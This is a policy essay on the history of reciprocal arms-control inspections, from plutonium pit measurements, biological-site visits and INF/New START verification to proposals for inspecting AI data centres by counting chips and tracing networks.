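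Both sides concluded that these measurements were inadequate because they showed that a container held a fair amount of plutonium, but not that the plutonium had come from a weapon. This was a greater problem in Russia's case. The United States had some plutonium that had never been in a weapon, but it had closed its last production reactors in 1988. Russia still ran three because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby towns. They produced about a tonne of plutonium a year, enough for 250 pits at an assumed four kilograms each. Russia could in principle have shown inspectors this new plutonium and left 250 warheads intact.

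### Three measurements and their results

The American delegation then proposed three measurements that together would make it reasonable to treat an object as a pit, though they could not prove that it was one. The delegation argued that a piece of weapons-grade plutonium with enough mass and the right shape might as well count as a pit.

The first measurement was the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains, and weapon makers want little of it. A low ratio therefore indicates weapons-grade material. A gamma-ray detector can measure this ratio through a container wall because the two emit gamma rays at different energies.

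The second measurement estimated the mass. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously at a known rate, so the neutron count gives a rough figure for the amount present. The ratio from the first measurement then gives the total plutonium. In an invented example, if the neutrons indicate 180 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, the container holds about three kilograms of plutonium. The estimate is rough because neutrons can set off further fissions inside the metal and because other reactions also produce neutrons.

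The third measurement was meant to distinguish a pit from scrap by its shape. At Rocky Flats the Americans had shown the visitors an X-ray-style image of an unclassified metal sphere in a container to illustrate what might be possible. The Russians made no such demonstration, and later discussions turned to less revealing ways of detecting shape.

Experts from both countries tested the equipment at Livermore in November 1994, on plutonium that did not come from weapons. They planned to use a common set of equipment, with gamma-ray detectors from the United States and neutron detectors from Russia. The measured ratio was within about 10% of the true value. The measured mass was generally within a factor of two, so a reading of three kilograms could mean anything from one and a half to six. Both teams accepted these two methods as technically adequate. They also demonstrated shape measurements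 but could not agree on whether these were adequate or appropriate, and some experts raised the possibility of doing without them.

The disagreement mattered because only shape could have distinguished a pit from a lump of new metal, and only if nobody had cast the new metal to look like a pit. The ratio could rule out ordinary power-station plutonium, but Russia's three production reactors made weapons-grade material, which would have passed that test and, in sufficient quantity, the mass test too. Without the shape, the United States would have learned less from the inspections about Russian dismantlement than Russia would have learned about American dismantlement.

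### Why the inspections never began

All three measurements could reveal information that one side or both considered secret, so the two governments needed a legal agreement before using them on real pits. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1994 to allow such an agreement, and negotiations began in 1995. The text was nearly complete late that year when the Russian government broke off the talks for a policy review. Technical experts kept meeting for another year and returned to Livermore in November 1996 to compare an American method of measuring shape, based on gamma rays, with a Russian one based on neutrons. But by mid-1997 the legal talks had not resumed, and no inspections had taken place.

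Bunn and Holdren attribute the Russian decision mainly to politics in Moscow. Because the draft would have permitted exchanges of many kinds of nuclear information, it involved the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the security service as well as the ministry of atomic energy. President Yeltsin faced an election in 1996 and then serious illness. Bunn and Holdren suggest that in these circumstances Russian officials saw considerable risk and little benefit in signing a document that could expose the country's nuclear secrets to the United States.

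Hafemeister, in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, adds that many American officials were equally unwilling to open their facilities, and that Washington never offered Russia a significant strategic or financial incentive. He takes these explanations from later work by Matthew Bunn, so they do not independently support Bunn and Holdren's account. He also reports a Russian fear that transparency would let the stronger party spy on the weaker. This is the security requirement as the weaker side sees it.

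The evidence only partly supports blaming the failure on unequal exposure. The immediate obstacle was an agreement much broader than the inspections required. Some Russian officials privately suggested a narrower one covering a single initiative, such as the plutonium inspections. They would hardly have done so if those inspections were what they feared most. The two sides could also have repeated the Rocky Flats measurements on each other's pits without a new agreement, because the results were not secret. Johnson and Gosnell report that both sides preferred the more intrusive scheme because it would do more to build confidence, but they ended up with neither scheme.

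The two sides in this case also had different things to hide, which complicates the idea that one side simply has more secrets. The United States protected its neutron counts, while Russia came to treat the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 as secret, according to Hafemeister. Any rule requiring both to display the same readings was likely to expose something one of them was determined to protect.

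### Measurements that hide what they measure

An information barrier, which shows inspectors only an agreed answer, might avoid this problem. An experiment in July 1989 shows why states would want one. American and Soviet scientists held a gamma-ray detector near a Soviet cruise-missile warhead aboard the *Slava*, a ship in the Black Sea, for 24 minutes. The readings showed that the warhead contained uranium and plutonium, and traces of uranium-232 revealed that the uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment. Von Hippel told the Senate committee that the heads of Russia's two weapons laboratories disagreed about whether the readings gave away secrets of the warhead's design, but agreed that it was possible to conceal those secrets and still use the readings as a fingerprint.

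The simplest system checks attributes, which are general properties that any warhead of the relevant kind should have. A device might show a green light if a container holds more than an agreed amount of plutonium and the plutonium is weapons-grade. The Americans did something similar at Rocky Flats. An attribute check hides the exact values, but a state can cheat by supplying any object that meets the thresholds. Raising the thresholds would make cheating harder but would also reveal more about real pits.

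In a template check, the parties first record the radiation from a warhead or pit that they accept as genuine, and a machine then indicates only whether each later object matches it. Bunn and Holdren describe this as one of the more promising ideas under consideration in 1997. Because a template uses many details at once, it can catch a substitute that would pass an attribute check. But if the first object was a fake, every identical fake will match it. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing the reference warhead at random from missiles already in service, since a state would be unlikely to put dummies on many of its own missiles just to deceive them.

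With either method, the inspectors must trust the device as well as the object. They worry that the host has added a hidden switch that turns on the green light, as the host's technicians did with laboratory instruments in 1967. The host worries that the device stores or transmits its readings. The inspectors would like to take the device apart after a measurement, but the host cannot allow this because secret data may still be inside. The parties could build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose some to dismantle and others to use. This makes tampering risky but cannot rule out a defect that nobody knows how to find. The Trilateral Initiative never solved this problem.

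Bunn and Holdren recount that a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences proposed a simpler way to hide the mass of individual plutonium pits. Inspectors would measure the total plutonium in a large number of containers, which would reveal the average mass of a pit but nothing about any particular one. Even this would have required the United States to declassify the average.

Zero-knowledge comparison, an idea from cryptography, goes further by never recording the secret. Alexander Glaser and colleagues described a version for warheads in *Nature* in June 2014, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* summarises it. A machine sends neutrons through a reference warhead and through the object to be checked, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that come out.

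Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring every total to the same number, say 1,000. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the host loads that detector with 700 counts. A genuine warhead then produces the same total everywhere, and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape or contents. If someone has removed material from the object, more neutrons get through at some positions, and a detector there might show 1,050.

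Neutron counts vary at random, by about 32 in a total of 1,000, so a difference of 50 at one detector could easily be chance. With ten times as many neutrons, the difference would be 500 and the random variation only about 100, which would be convincing.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake, so it prepares two sets that should be identical, and the inspectors decide at random which to use with the reference warhead and which with the other object. A host that had prepared one set for a real warhead and one for a fake would have a 50% chance of being caught in each round and 97% over five rounds. The inspectors no longer need to trust a computer that has handled secret data, but they still have to trust that the reference warhead is real, because two identical fakes would pass.

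The 2014 results came from calculations of what would happen if someone diverted material from a test object. They are good evidence that the principle works, but weaker evidence that inspectors could use it in an active weapons plant, where they would also have to track each warhead from the missile to the machine.

An information barrier might also have removed the legal obstacle that stopped the inspections of the 1990s. Hafemeister reasons that if no secret data reach the inspector, the two countries would not seem to need an agreement to exchange them. But an Energy Department study expected monitoring at a low level of secrecy to give at most moderate confidence that dismantlement had taken place, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoE on Verifiable Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads*. Confirming that an actual weapon had been taken apart would require exchanging secret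 design information.

### Access in return for money

While reciprocal inspections stalled, the United States paid for access to Russian nuclear plants. From 1991 Congress funded the secure transport, storage and destruction of former Soviet weapons through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The president first had to certify that Russia was committed to not reusing material from the destroyed weapons in new ones and to helping the United States verify their destruction, but the United States accepted no such obligations itself.

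Von Hippel told the Senate Armed Services Committee in August 1992 that the Russian government had repeatedly said it wanted reciprocity, and that there were limits to what the United States could ask of Russia alone, even in exchange for aid. Senator Strom Thurmond doubted that giving complete access to Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States dismantled its warheads, was in the national interest. The Senate nevertheless adopted an amendment by Senator Joseph Biden directing the president to seek reciprocal inspections of warhead stockpiles in connection with any further treaty on strategic arms. The amendment encouraged American research on monitoring warheads, but the treaty that Presidents Bush and Putin signed in 2002 included no such inspections.

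The purchase of Russian uranium went much better. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, which Russian plants would first dilute into reactor fuel. American inspectors could observe the dilution at a junction of three pipes. One carried uranium enriched to 90%, another uranium at 1.5%, and the third the mixture at about 4.4%. At these levels, each kilogram of weapons uranium makes about 30 kilograms of fuel. By the end of 2002, Russia had turned 171 tonnes of weapons uranium into 5,027 tonnes of fuel, a ratio of about 29, so the totals were at least consistent with the declared process.

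The inspectors also visited the plants where workers cut up weapon components, and roughly measured enrichment through closed containers. According to Hafemeister, a prepayment of $100 million helped persuade Russia to accept closer monitoring, which eventually allowed up to 24 inspections a year and a permanent office. But the inspectors did not follow the uranium all the way from the warhead, and by the end of 2002 only one of the three relevant plants had adequate monitoring equipment. They could be confident that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium, but spot checks left them less sure where it had come from.

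In return, Russian inspectors had a permanent presence at the American plant that received the fuel and often visited the factories that made it into fuel assemblies, to confirm that the United States used it only for peaceful purposes. As at Votkinsk and Magna, the two states had similar rights at very different sites. The Americans saw plants that handled weapon components, while the Russians saw part of the civilian fuel industry. Russia accepted this exchange and had received about $2.5 billion by the end of 2002.

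Because access was paid for, it depended partly on the uranium market. The price of natural uranium fell by more than half between 1996 and 2000, the expected value of the contract dropped from $12 billion to $8 billion, and the agreement nearly collapsed several times.

Money was less effective at Mayak, in the Urals, where the United States was helping Russia build a store for surplus plutonium and uranium. The first wing was to hold 25,000 containers and cost about $500 million, of which the Americans would pay 90%. Under a draft agreement, American inspectors could visit six times and scan up to 120 containers each year. If one container in a hundred held something other than what Russia had declared, inspectors scanning 120 at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

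Russian officials asked what inspections the United States would accept at its own stores of weapon components. Bunn and Holdren report that by mid-1997 the United States had no clear answer, which caused significant suspicion. It had also failed to explain how its rights at Mayak would fit with mutual reciprocal inspections and planned IAEA checks. At the end of 2002, the two countries had still not settled what inspectors could measure at Mayak.

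The United States did give Russia some access. In November 1996 ten Russian nuclear scientists toured the plutonium store at Rocky Flats to see how the IAEA checked surplus American material, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US Opens Nuclear Doors to Russians*. The newspaper wrote that 12 tons of plutonium were under these checks, but Bunn and Holdren's figures of two tonnes of plutonium and ten of uranium are probably right. One of the visitors, Nikolai Khlebnikov of the Russian atomic energy ministry, said that Russia could not afford to meet American standards of security and safety. The tour was useful, but it gave Russia no continuing right to inspect.

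Russia found another way to protect its secrets at Mayak. It planned to melt down the pits, blend plutonium from different stocks to disguise the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and cast the metal into two-kilogram balls. Inspectors could then measure the balls without learning about any weapon, but they would lose most of the evidence that the plutonium had come from weapons. The United States had wanted to measure the pits before Russia melted them, but appears to have relaxed this demand. It also offered $650 million towards the plant that would process the pits. By the end of 2002 Russia had refused the money, and Hafemeister thinks it probably did so to protect secret information.

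The uranium purchase gave Russia money and gave both sides access. At Mayak, Russia was offered money but no clear reciprocal rights, while mutual reciprocal inspections offered it those rights but little money. These three cases suggest that Russia wanted both, but they are too few to establish this, and the difference in materials is another possible explanation. Diluted uranium is valuable as fuel and reveals little about a warhead, whereas plutonium was expensive to use as fuel and Russia was storing much of it in the shape of its weapons.

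## When one side cannot open its doors as easily

Governments owned the stores at Mayak and Rocky Flats and could order their staff to admit visitors. Other sites belong to companies or lie in allied countries, so a government can struggle to open them even when it wants to honour the exchange.

### Russian institutes and Western drug companies

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large Soviet weapons programme. Much of the research took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. When Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev with this, he invited them to see for themselves. In *The Trilateral Agreement*, David Kelly (2002) recounts the visits that followed. Kelly, a British government microbiologist,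 was the only person to take part in every visit, so he knew the sites well but was hardly neutral.

In January 1991 a joint team toured four Biopreparat institutes. Long negotiations over the terms had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk the hosts closed the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At another institute technicians admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

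Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to make visits of their own. In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, three of them military. It found storage bunkers and derelict filling lines from the weapons programme that the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans were preserving the ability to restart it.

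Russia, the United States and Britain formalized the exchange on 14 September 1992. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time if visitors respected commercial secrets, and all three countries were to host visits in rounds of four. The agreement did not settle how visitors might enter military laboratories. Kelly also found it unclear whether Russia was to receive as many visits as the United States and Britain together or as many as each of them.

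| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov, an institute for animal viruses; Berdsk, a chemical plant |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk, a chemical plant; Obolensk, for the second time |
| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer sites at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island, a government centre for animal diseases |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

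In Russia the two sides argued over what counted as one site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors suspected. Russia drew the boundaries by legal ownership, so a neighbouring building could count as a separate site, which the visitors could enter only by giving up a visit elsewhere. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they still found aerosol test chambers, large production halls in hardened buildings and room for weapons-filling lines. Kelly judged that these finds confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the convention after 1975, though no single find was conclusive.

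Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. At Vigo, where the United States had prepared to produce anthrax at the end of the Second World War, the visitors found remains from the 1940s. Russia suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but the company had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Government advisers helped it prepare, and it handled the Russian requests comfortably. Kelly thought none of the companies was likely to have lost commercial secrets.

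Private ownership made these visits harder to arrange but probably more revealing. The Russian government could open its institutes by decree, but it could just as easily tell them to prepare, which gave it more control over what inspectors saw. Kelly observed that the Russian sites had clearly prepared, whereas the company visits were closer to surprise inspections.

The visits stopped after this round because the talks turned to military laboratories and stalled. New draft rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives in advance. In April 1994 the United States and Britain described their past weapons programmes in confidence, but Russia did not. Its presentation in October fell well short of what the other two expected. Russia would not admit the United States and Britain to its military biological sites, and the three could not agree on how to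 reach relevant sites in other countries, including the former Soviet republics. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and received no reply.

Kelly partly blames reciprocity. The Americans and British were investigating a suspected violation, and the return visits shifted attention to Western companies and gave Russia a chance to make its own accusations. He concedes that reciprocity also kept the process alive and probably helped Moscow persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in. His objection is sound for an investigation, where suspicion is unequal from the start. Russia had many more sites that deserved a visit than the other two countries, so with equal numbers of visits, Russian inspectors would soon have had little left worth seeing. But Russia probably would not have kept admitting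 teams without return visits, and the military sites remained closed even with them.

Kelly reports that Pfizer's hostile reaction to the visits, and later that of the American drug industry's trade association, contributed to the United States' decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention.

### Warrants and managed access

Pfizer let the Russians in, however reluctantly. If it had refused, the American government might have had to go to court. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, a 1978 case about workplace safety, the Supreme Court ruled that a business can usually demand a warrant before government inspectors enter its private premises. The Court had held in *Reid v. Covert* in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights, so signing a treaty doesn't remove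 the need for a warrant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention raised this problem on a much larger scale, because its inspectors routinely visit private plants that handle chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. When the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, it required the president to certify what the government would do if an owner refused entry. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, officials would obtain an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspection follows a neutral general plan. For a challenge inspection, in which another member alleges a violation, they would need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the allegation is true.

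The accusing state might be relying on an informant or an intercepted message that it would never show to an American judge. American officials would then have to argue in court, against an American company, that a rival's suspicion was well founded, without the best evidence for it.

The convention requires a member facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way. The constitutional clause applies to every member, but it restricts inspectors only in countries where a court can refuse the government.

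Once a warrant has let inspectors in, managed access determines what they see. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms that they pick at random. If a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may choose ten, the host cannot know which ones to clean, but the inspectors have only a one in four chance of entering any particular room. Kelly's experience in Russia suggests that such limits work only if the host is otherwise cooperative, since inspectors tend to assume the worst about whatever the host covers up.

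The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Fourth Amendment required neither restriction, and other members could copy them. The legislation and detailed rules took so long that inspectors did not visit private American plants until 2000, three years after the convention took effect. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no American judge had to rule on a criminal warrant for one in that time.

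### The American retreat of 1987

American officials had also worried about private property during the INF negotiations. In March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of any suspect site, along with permanent monitors at missile plants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, officials settled the details the same week they met representatives of the five European countries that had agreed to take American missiles.

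The Soviet Union then accepted inspections at any time and place. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), this surprised the Americans, and in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a regime that went further than the United States was ready for. Glitman, the American negotiator, doubted that Moscow would have carried out everything it offered. In ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history interview, he also describes how his own side's demands had grown. Whenever his team closed one loophole, it imagined another, until the inspection plan extended to the cereal factory.

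On 25 August 1987 the United States presented a much smaller verification plan in Geneva, with fewer surprise inspections and no monitors at missile plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported the official explanation that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles altogether, and that a total ban would be easier to check than the earlier plan, under which each side would have kept 100 warheads. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley denied that the United States had softened its position, but other officials told the newspaper that the old plan would have helped the Soviets spy on sites unrelated to arms control. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets must not use verification to acquire American technology.

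Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the stricter plan because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association exaggerated when he told the magazine that nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean for the United States. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a study of an earlier proposal to freeze some of the shorter-range missiles, had examined how reciprocal inspections would affect the American Pershings. But officials would not have learned much about private factories from a study of Pershing deployments.

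Better evidence comes from *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a secret staff paper that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It says that the United States reconsidered suspect-site inspections after Moscow accepted the total ban. Because any inspection right would be reciprocal, officials weighed its benefits against Soviet access to sensitive sites and private property in the United States. They concluded that something short of "anywhere, anytime" inspection served American interests better. The paper's readers included senators whose votes the treaty needed, but admitting that the United States had given up inspections to protect its own plants was unlikely to win over the treaty's critics.

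Both explanations are probably true, but of different parts of the plan. A total ban was a good reason to drop the plant monitors, since there would be no legal production to watch. It was a weaker reason to give up suspect-site inspections, a decision that fear of exposure explains better. A ban does make a hidden missile harder to maintain and test, but inspectors would have as much trouble finding it as they would under a limit of 100 warheads.

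It also helps that the demand was not entirely sincere. Time reported that some hard-liners had seen it as a way to make the Soviets reject a treaty. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that the treaty's central aim had a similar origin. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose a total ban in 1981 partly because an administration seeking money for new weapons had to appear interested in arms control. The Soviet Union accepted the ban as well six years later.

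In October the Soviet Union disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike, which meant there would be legal production to monitor after all. According to the agency, the Soviets then proposed that Americans monitor Votkinsk, reviving an idea the United States had dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the American official's story that Moscow had thought the demand was a bluff. Both accounts are American, and the agency's is more detailed.

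Reciprocity could widen access as well as narrow it. In the last days of the talks, Soviet negotiators wanted to look into any container big enough to hold the Pershing II's smallest stage, but would not let the Americans do the same for the SS-20. Glitman knew that Congress would object to unequal terms, so he refused and walked out. The chief Soviet negotiator followed him and agreed to equal terms. The negotiators did not restore suspect-site inspections, and short-notice inspections were limited to "INF-related sites", according to a White House summary in the Reagan Library (1988).

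### Consent from the countries that host missiles

Even at those sites the United States could not always grant access by itself. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, all 429 deployed American missiles and all nine of their operating bases were in Western Europe in November 1987. Only 146 of the Soviet Union's 857 deployed missiles were abroad, in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Washington therefore needed an ally's permission to open any of its operating bases, while Moscow could open most of its bases on its own authority.

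The United States obtained this permission on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed, in an agreement with West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each of the five also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union, in which the host country agreed to admit Soviet inspectors and the Soviet Union promised to follow the treaty's rules while they were there. The United States exchanged identical notes with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The American and Soviet delegations in Geneva drafted the text for everyone, because the United States and its allies had not wanted the host countries to negotiate directly with the Soviet Union.

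The host countries took on work without becoming parties to the treaty or gaining any right to inspect. They had to answer notifications at any hour and approve an inspection team's flight plan within 90 minutes of receiving it. Their officers could join the American escorts, and the hosts controlled the route to the base. A host could reject a particular inspector in some circumstances but had no general right to refuse a visit.

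These arrangements worked because the hosts consented in advance, with a deadline for each step. To stop a visit, a government would have had to break its own agreement. The hosts were also allies of the party under inspection and wanted the treaty to succeed. A state with data centres abroad might need similar consent from countries with less reason to help.

### Flights, visas and the end of New START inspections

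New START needed no host-country agreements, because neither side based its strategic missiles abroad. But inspectors still had to cross other countries' airspace. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments then closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and restricted visas and payments.

On 8 August 2022 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia was temporarily exempting its facilities from inspection, under a treaty clause meant for exceptional cases. It said the United States wanted to restart inspections on terms that ignored the new situation. The ministry argued that this would give Washington a unilateral advantage and in effect deprive Russia of its right to inspect, because Russian inspectors could no longer count on normal flights or transit visas, while American inspectors faced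 no such difficulties. The State Department replied that American sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Washington could exempt an inspection flight from its own restrictions, but it could not lift a European or Canadian ban. The INF Treaty had required a host to clear a Soviet flight within 90 minutes, but the countries between Moscow and Washington had made no such commitment in 2022. The Russian complaint therefore described a real asymmetry of access, which equal rights on paper did not correct.

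The problem was also fairly small. Russia could send at most 18 inspection teams a year, and a few governments could have arranged permits for that many flights if everyone had wanted the visits to continue. The treaty's commission could have discussed the problem in Cairo at the end of November, but Russia postponed the meeting shortly before it was due to begin, and Russian officials linked the postponement to the war in Ukraine.

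President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023. He repeated that Russia could not carry out proper inspections of its own, but most of his argument was about the war. He said the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases. He called it absurd for the same countries to ask to inspect such bases. He also wanted any future talks to take account of British and French nuclear weapons.

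Russia's next actions are better evidence of its reasons than the speech. It stopped exchanging the treaty's data and sending most of its notifications. Governments can do both electronically, without travel, so flight bans and visa problems cannot explain that decision. They may explain some of the decision in August, though even then Russia could have been using a real difficulty as an excuse.

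Perkovich sees the suspension as part of a decline in arms control that began before the invasion, by which time the two sides had abandoned several other agreements, including the INF Treaty. He also quotes Putin saying in February 2023 that the West's one goal was to break up Russia. A government that believes this, or finds it useful to say so, has little reason to admit American officers to its missile bases, even if its own inspectors can fly to the United States without difficulty. Inspections had not resumed when New START expired in February 2026.

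### Replacing visits with satellites

If travel and entry are the problem, the two sides could try to do without them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes doing this through "cooperative technical means". The two sides would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and expose their weapons to each other's satellites at agreed times. Mobile launchers and bombers could carry codes large enough to read from space, and radar could reveal unusual traffic around warhead stores. The agreement could be informal, which might make it easier for China and other nuclear states to join.

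The INF Treaty offers a modest precedent, since the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters to American satellites on request. This did not require visas for inspectors or permission from a company or host country.

The greatest loss would be in counting warheads. The Federation of American Scientists suggests replacing the inspectors' count of re-entry vehicles with either a fixed rule or a display. New START already had a fixed rule for bombers, each of which counted as one warhead whatever it carried. A similar rule for missiles would be easy to verify because it wouldn't depend on what each missile carries. But if the rule assigned four warheads to every missile of a type that can hold up to eight, a state with 100 of them would have 400 warheads on paper and could actually have anything from 100 to 800.

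A display would provide more information, but its value depends on who chooses the missile and when. If the host knows a week ahead which silo it must open, it can take warheads off that missile and leave the others as they are. The observing side would have to name the silo at short notice, as an inspection team does on arrival, and the host would have to open it before it had time to change anything. Clouds or orbital timing could then prevent a satellite from seeing the open silo, so each side would need several satellites.

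Displaying missiles to satellites could also make secrets harder to protect. Every government and company with a camera overhead may see an uncovered missile, whereas only a few escorted people from one country see it during an on-site inspection. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles individually, as long as the covers still allowed an accurate count, but it could not control who saw the display. The state with more and better satellites would also learn more from the same display.

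Satellites would be even less useful at the sites in the biological agreement. The fermenters at Berdsk and the test chambers at Obolensk were indoors, and a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant from above. The Federation of American Scientists makes no claim about such places. It proposes the scheme as an interim measure that would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would make cheating more expensive.

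The scheme would remove the obstacles that Russia complained about in August 2022, but not the ones that followed. It depends on the data exchanges and notifications that Russia halted in 2023, and on both governments opening silos on request, which either could refuse to do as easily as it can refuse a visa.

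## Inspecting data centres on both sides

Satellites can show more of a data centre than of a vaccine plant, because thousands of AI chips need a large power supply and cooling equipment that stands in the open. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, follows a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. It counts a building as operational once the structure is complete and the fans on its cooling towers are turning. From these signs, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply, it puts the campus in August 2026 at 170 megawatts, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

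The figure for computing power is inferred, because nobody can count the chips from outside the buildings. Epoch AI also cautions that the buildings on a campus may not share a network, which affects whether they can be used together for one large training run. Inspectors inside the buildings could count the chips and check how the buildings are connected.

### What a visiting team could check

No treaty yet provides for reciprocal inspections of data centres, but they could follow the same cycle as missile inspections. Each side would declare the number, type and serial numbers of the chips in each data centre, along with its power supply and a plan of its network.

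Counting the chips is the easy part of an inspection because they sit in racks of similar servers. Inspectors can count the racks and open a random sample. If a campus has 200,000 chips and 1% of them have serial numbers that are not in the declaration, inspectors who check 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip.

Matching serial numbers would confirm that these chips are on the list, but not that the list is complete. To check that it is complete, the inspecting party has to know where chips have gone since they left the factory. It could ask for the manufacturer's sales records and query any chip that the other state bought but never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests locating the chips at one point in time, through declarations and visits or by monitoring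 the plants that make them. Security cameras would then show whether any left their data centre. Monitoring a chip factory would resemble the portal monitoring of missiles at Votkinsk, but chips are much easier to smuggle out.

Inspectors can use electricity consumption as a separate check on the count, but only if they know what kind of chip the site uses. According to Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, a campus in Tennessee, uses about 0.8. A reading of 100 megawatts could therefore mean 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger but 118,000 at Colossus 2.

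Inspectors could also trace the network cables. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of updates in a distributed training run. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code.

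Showing that a building has no hidden rooms would be harder. INF inspectors could look into any space large enough for a missile, but a useful number of chips fits into a much smaller one. A team could compare the floor plan with the outside dimensions and account for all the power and cooling entering the building, since undeclared chips would need both. These checks could make inspectors fairly confident about one building, but not about its neighbours. The treaty would need to define a site by its fence or its power supply to avoid another dispute like the one over site boundaries at Berdsk.

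None of these checks would tell inspectors what the chips were computing, which is a separate problem.

### Three proposals

Scher and Thiergart think that states could begin physical inspections immediately, and that access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. They would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to find, several small sites may soon be able to work as one, and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. This would spare the host a visit and might reveal only the chip's general location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

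*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers both declared and undeclared computing, and describes six "layers" of verification. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two others use external devices, namely taps on network cables and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The rest rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed, but only the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Their success would depend on how many staff knew about a violation and how loyal those staff were. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

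The choice between built-in and external equipment affects the two countries differently. Many of China's chips come from American companies, so a Chinese operator that relied on the chips' security features would have to trust a rival's design. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of built-in features. External devices that both governments had examined would avoid part of this problem, and engineers could attach some of them to chips already in use.

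Harack, Trager and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, are more explicit about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could verify an agreement to pool resources today, but not rules on what data centres compute. They expect that states could verify such rules after five years of serious effort. States would have to install specialised verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre, verified by both sides, to run confidential checks. For AI-enabled weapons, the group expects verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

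Physical inspections could still start now, because it is much easier to establish where the chips are than to prove that nobody has used them for a forbidden training run. Two governments could begin with hardware and add rules on computation later, but until then each would know only how much the other was able to compute.

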